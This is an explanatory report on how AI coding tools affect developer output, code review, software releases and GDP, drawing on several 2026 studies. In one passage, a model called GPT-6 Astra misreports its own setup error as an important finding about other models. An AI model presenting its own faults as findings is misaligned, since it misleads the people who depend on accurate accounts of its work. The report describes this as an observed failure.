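He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate. The remaining factor of about 1.43 reached all developers in the same months, whether or not they used AI. It may include effects of both the target itself and AI tools such as automated code reviewers. AI's contribution could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5-fold to 2.09-fold. The alternative methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give much lower figures, one of which, 1.18, is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

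Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Bug fixes increased more than new features did, though some of the bugs may have come from the new AI-written code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company also recorded its spending, which gives a rough idea of the return on extra inference. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. On average, each doubling of spending went with about 13% more pull requests. Returns diminished steeply, but tokens were so cheap that the extra spending may still have been worthwhile. If AI caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost about $45 in Claude Code tokens, which is less than the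 cost of an hour of a programmer's time. That figure excludes spending on the company's other AI coding tool and the time colleagues spent on review.

The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Productive developers also have more work to give to an AI, so this doesn't show that light users would have tripled their output by using more tokens. AI use raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase was not statistically significant.

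### Review did not keep up

The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

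These shares apply to a total that tripled, so people did not review less code than before. The number of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11% of the original total to 32% of the new one.

The drop in review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are weak tests, though. A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem soon and undoes the change, so the measure misses hidden faults and code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

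Changes labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other changes of similar size. Open-source projects show a similar loss of human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

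### From code to software that people use

Merging a code change is only one step toward releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use by more than 100,000 developers with their activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They used a matched event study, which pairs developers who adopt a tool with similar developers who have not and compares the two groups before and after adoption.

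Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. Releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately, but total usage did not increase.

Matching makes the groups similar only in the characteristics that researchers can observe. A developer who adopts an agent because a big project is about to start would have written more code anyway. This could inflate the 180% figure, but it would not as easily explain the large gap between commits and releases by the same people.

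Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human steps between writing code and publishing it, such as testing and deciding what to include. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is lower than most values in the growth models described earlier. If the two inputs have equal weights, unlimited AI work would then raise output by only 26%.

The gap has other possible explanations. Quartz notes that code written today may reach users weeks or months later, and agents that work on their own became widely available only in mid-2025, so the gap may narrow. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which never appears in a marketplace and may be where AI helps most.

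Total usage is also a poor measure of value. People have limited time for apps, so a better budgeting app can replace a worse one and benefit its users without raising total usage. But new apps that nobody opens are worth very little, however cheaply their developers made them.

### Why more copies do not finish a failed task

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard for employees, which suggests why people remain part of the process. The best models' work met only 65% of the criteria in October. Hong and colleagues explain that an employee whose work met that share would have to revise it or start again.

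Some of the mistakes were errors of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a chart too crowded to read.

Running more copies helps only if some of them avoid these mistakes and someone can tell which ones did. Suppose a task has 20 criteria. If every copy meets the same 13, a thousand copies produce a thousand reports with the same seven failures. If each copy instead has an independent 65% chance of meeting each criterion, about one report in 5,500 meets all 20. An editor who spent ten minutes on each report would need more than 900 hours, on average, to find one that does. A copy of the model could do the checking,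 but in the GPT-6 Astra example a model failed to recognize its own error.

Better models now meet the required standard on at least one task. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Running more copies of a model cannot bring it up to the standard, but extra copies become more valuable once the model meets it, because a company can then use as many as it has charts to make.

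### Building data centers and using them

National statistics combine two different effects of AI. GDP counts a data center as investment when companies build it, even if the chips later sit idle. The benefits of using AI appear separately, when businesses produce more with the same workers and equipment.

In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that by the end of the year, capital spending by the largest data center operators would exceed the cash generated by their operations. They also reported that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

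Not all of this spending adds to US output, because GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $100 billion on a data center, including $60 billion on imported chips and equipment, investment rises by $100 billion but GDP rises by only $40 billion. Investment also adds to growth only while it is increasing. If the company spends the same amount the next year, GDP stays at its new level. If it then stops building, GDP falls by $40 billion, even if the data center's users have all become more productive.

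The use of AI is harder to find in the national accounts. Tokens that a business buys count as a cost, like electricity. If a business spends $1 million on tokens and produces nothing extra, the AI company and its suppliers contribute $1 million more to GDP and the business contributes $1 million less. GDP rises only if the tokens lead to more output somewhere. Statisticians also value the software that a business writes for itself largely by the cost of writing it, which is mostly wages. If the same staff write twice as much useful software with AI, the recorded value may hardly change.

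Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, does not separate the two effects either. Its growth has two main parts:

growth in output per hour = contribution of more equipment per hour + growth in total factor productivity

Output per hour can grow because workers have more equipment or because total factor productivity rises, meaning that the same amounts of labor and equipment produce more. Data centers employ few people and contain very expensive equipment, so building more of them can raise output per hour through the added equipment alone. Gains from using AI should appear mainly as higher total factor productivity in the industries that buy tokens, rather than in those that sell them. Better management or a recovery in demand could produce the same increase.

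The software studies suggest how large an effect on GDP to expect. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If the whole industry matched the 46% gain in pull requests, and each pull request was worth as much as before, GDP would be about 0.9% higher. If output rose only as much as releases did, by 30%, the gain would be 0.6%. If output followed total app usage, there would be no gain. Spread over two years, even the largest of these gains would add less than half a percentage point a year to growth, which ordinary swings in the economy could easily hide. Programmers in banks, factories and other industries would add something to these figures.

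Earlier tools had a much smaller effect. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* that estimated the productivity gain from AI at 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. Across the software industry, that gain equals about 0.07% of GDP, which is too small to detect in national figures from those years.

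Employment figures have the same problem, because one national total includes both electricians who wire data centers and clerks whose work an AI takes over, and the first group can grow while the second shrinks. The number of jobs also depends on what companies do with higher productivity. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code. Some of the additional contributors were probably existing employees, since managers increased their output more than any other group. This was one growing company with an ambitious target, but its output per developer rose without a fall in the number of developers.

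A better test would compare occupations that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not, before and after AI tools arrived. This would help separate the effects of AI use from those of the construction boom. It would not show whether companies were replacing people because they ran more copies of an AI system or because the copies had become more capable.

### Separating scale from better models

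Three important models came out during the period that He and colleagues studied, and the company's logs did not record which one each developer used. They tested whether, after each release, developers who used AI pulled further ahead of those who did not. None of the three differences was statistically significant. But only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, so the test could have missed a large effect. And if a new model helped everyone in the same month, for example through automated review, the method counts its effect as part of the general trend.

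Logs of which model each person used would probably not solve this, because developers moved to each new model over several months while also using more tokens and gaining experience. OpenAI's data has the same problem, because researchers got more agents, better models and more chips at the same time.

An experiment could separate these effects by assigning both the model and the budget at random. One group of teams would keep an old model with a small token budget, another would get the old model with a large budget, and two more would get a new model with each budget. Here are invented results for such an experiment, in accepted changes per developer per month:

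| | Small token budget | Large token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 23 |
| New model | 25 | 34 |

More tokens alone add three changes, and a better model alone adds five. Together they add 14, so six of those depend on having both. A company that compared only its first year (20 changes) with its second (34) could credit the whole gain to either one.

The experiment would have to assign whole teams rather than individual developers, because developers share reviewers. If one person's agents fill the review queue, colleagues in the comparison group slow down, which makes the agents look better than they are. Also varying the time available for review would show whether review limits the gain from extra copies. The experiment would need to last many months, since He and colleagues found that most of the gain came with experience. It should count the changes still in use at the end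 rather than the changes merged. An open-weight model would suit the first two groups, because its developer cannot withdraw or update a copy the company has downloaded.

Spending limits offer a cheaper test of what extra tokens are worth. When Uber capped its employees' spending on AI coding tools, those who had been spending more than the cap had to cut back, while those just below it could carry on as before. Both groups could still use the same models. Any drop in the first group's finished work relative to the second's would estimate the value of the tokens they gave up. The estimate would apply only to the last tokens that heavy users buy, which are probably the least valuable.
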